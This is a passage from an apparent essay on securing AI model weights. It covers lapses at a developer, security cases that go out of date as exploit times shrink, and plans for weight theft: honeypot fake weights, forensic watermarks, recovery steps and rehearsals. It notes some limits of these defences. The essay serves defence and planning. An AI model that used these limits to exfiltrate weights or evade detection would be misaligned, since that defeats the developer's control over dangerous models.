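Anthropic also had three lapses in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming agent. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. As the essay describes them, none of these incidents was a theft of weights, so a claim limited to weight theft would have remained true. Such a claim would not cover the April incident, in which the group was able to use the model without stealing it.

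Attackers are also improving quickly, so claims about a system's security soon go out of date. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI systems' cyber capabilities on test tasks now double at least every four months, where they previously doubled every eight. At that rate they grow at least eightfold in a year. The number of successful attacks may not grow as fast, but a red team's failure to break into a system in January is still weak evidence that attackers will fail in December.

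According to the same essay, the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Under RAND's SL3 list, developers have seven days to install critical updates on the systems that serve customers. A developer that met this deadline in 2022 would usually have installed the update months before attackers could exploit the flaw, but now it could be exposed for more than six days while following the rule perfectly.

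A security case should therefore have an expiry date, and some of its assumptions need separate expiry dates. In 2022, it was reasonable to assume that attackers needed at least a week to exploit a new flaw. A developer that still assumed this in 2026 would have a model gap even if its system had not changed.

### Planning for theft

If the developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of theft in a year, it should also plan for a theft happening. Early detection helps most while the copying is still going on. A thief copying 10 kilobytes a second would have about 4.3 gigabytes if staff stopped the copying after five days. That is 0.2 per cent of the full weights, which is probably useless, but it is more than a fifth of a copy compressed 100-fold.

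RAND suggests placing fake weights on a poorly protected server, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens them. Employees would have no reason to use that server, so the alarm should produce far fewer false reports than a detector that looks for unusual behaviour. But many of RAND's experts thought these traps ineffective, and a thief who already knows where the real weights are has no reason to open the fake ones.

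Brown and colleagues recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that can identify a stolen model. They found that it needs few resources and is reasonably robust, and they preferred it to the other defences they tested. If each site's copy had its own pattern, investigators who obtained the stolen model could also work out which site had leaked it. The watermark can't stop the theft, and it helps only if someone obtains the stolen copy.

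Recovering from the theft of model weights is harder than recovering from most data thefts, because nobody can disable stolen weights the way a bank cancels a card or a company changes its passwords. The developer can replace the keys, close the route the thief used and protect its next model. It can also warn people the stolen model might be used against. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer could use its own copy to find them first and tell the software's owners.

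Developers can do much of the useful work before a model is stolen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that they keep an inventory of their internal models, including versions without safeguards and versions deliberately trained to misbehave, and that they secure the riskier ones more strongly. A developer could also delete models it no longer needs, which costs less than guarding them and works however capable the attacker is.

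The plan should name who can shut down the outbound connections at night, who calls the authorities, and who decides what to tell customers. Staff can rehearse it in a few hours by pretending that the weights have been stolen, and everyone can see whether the rehearsal worked.
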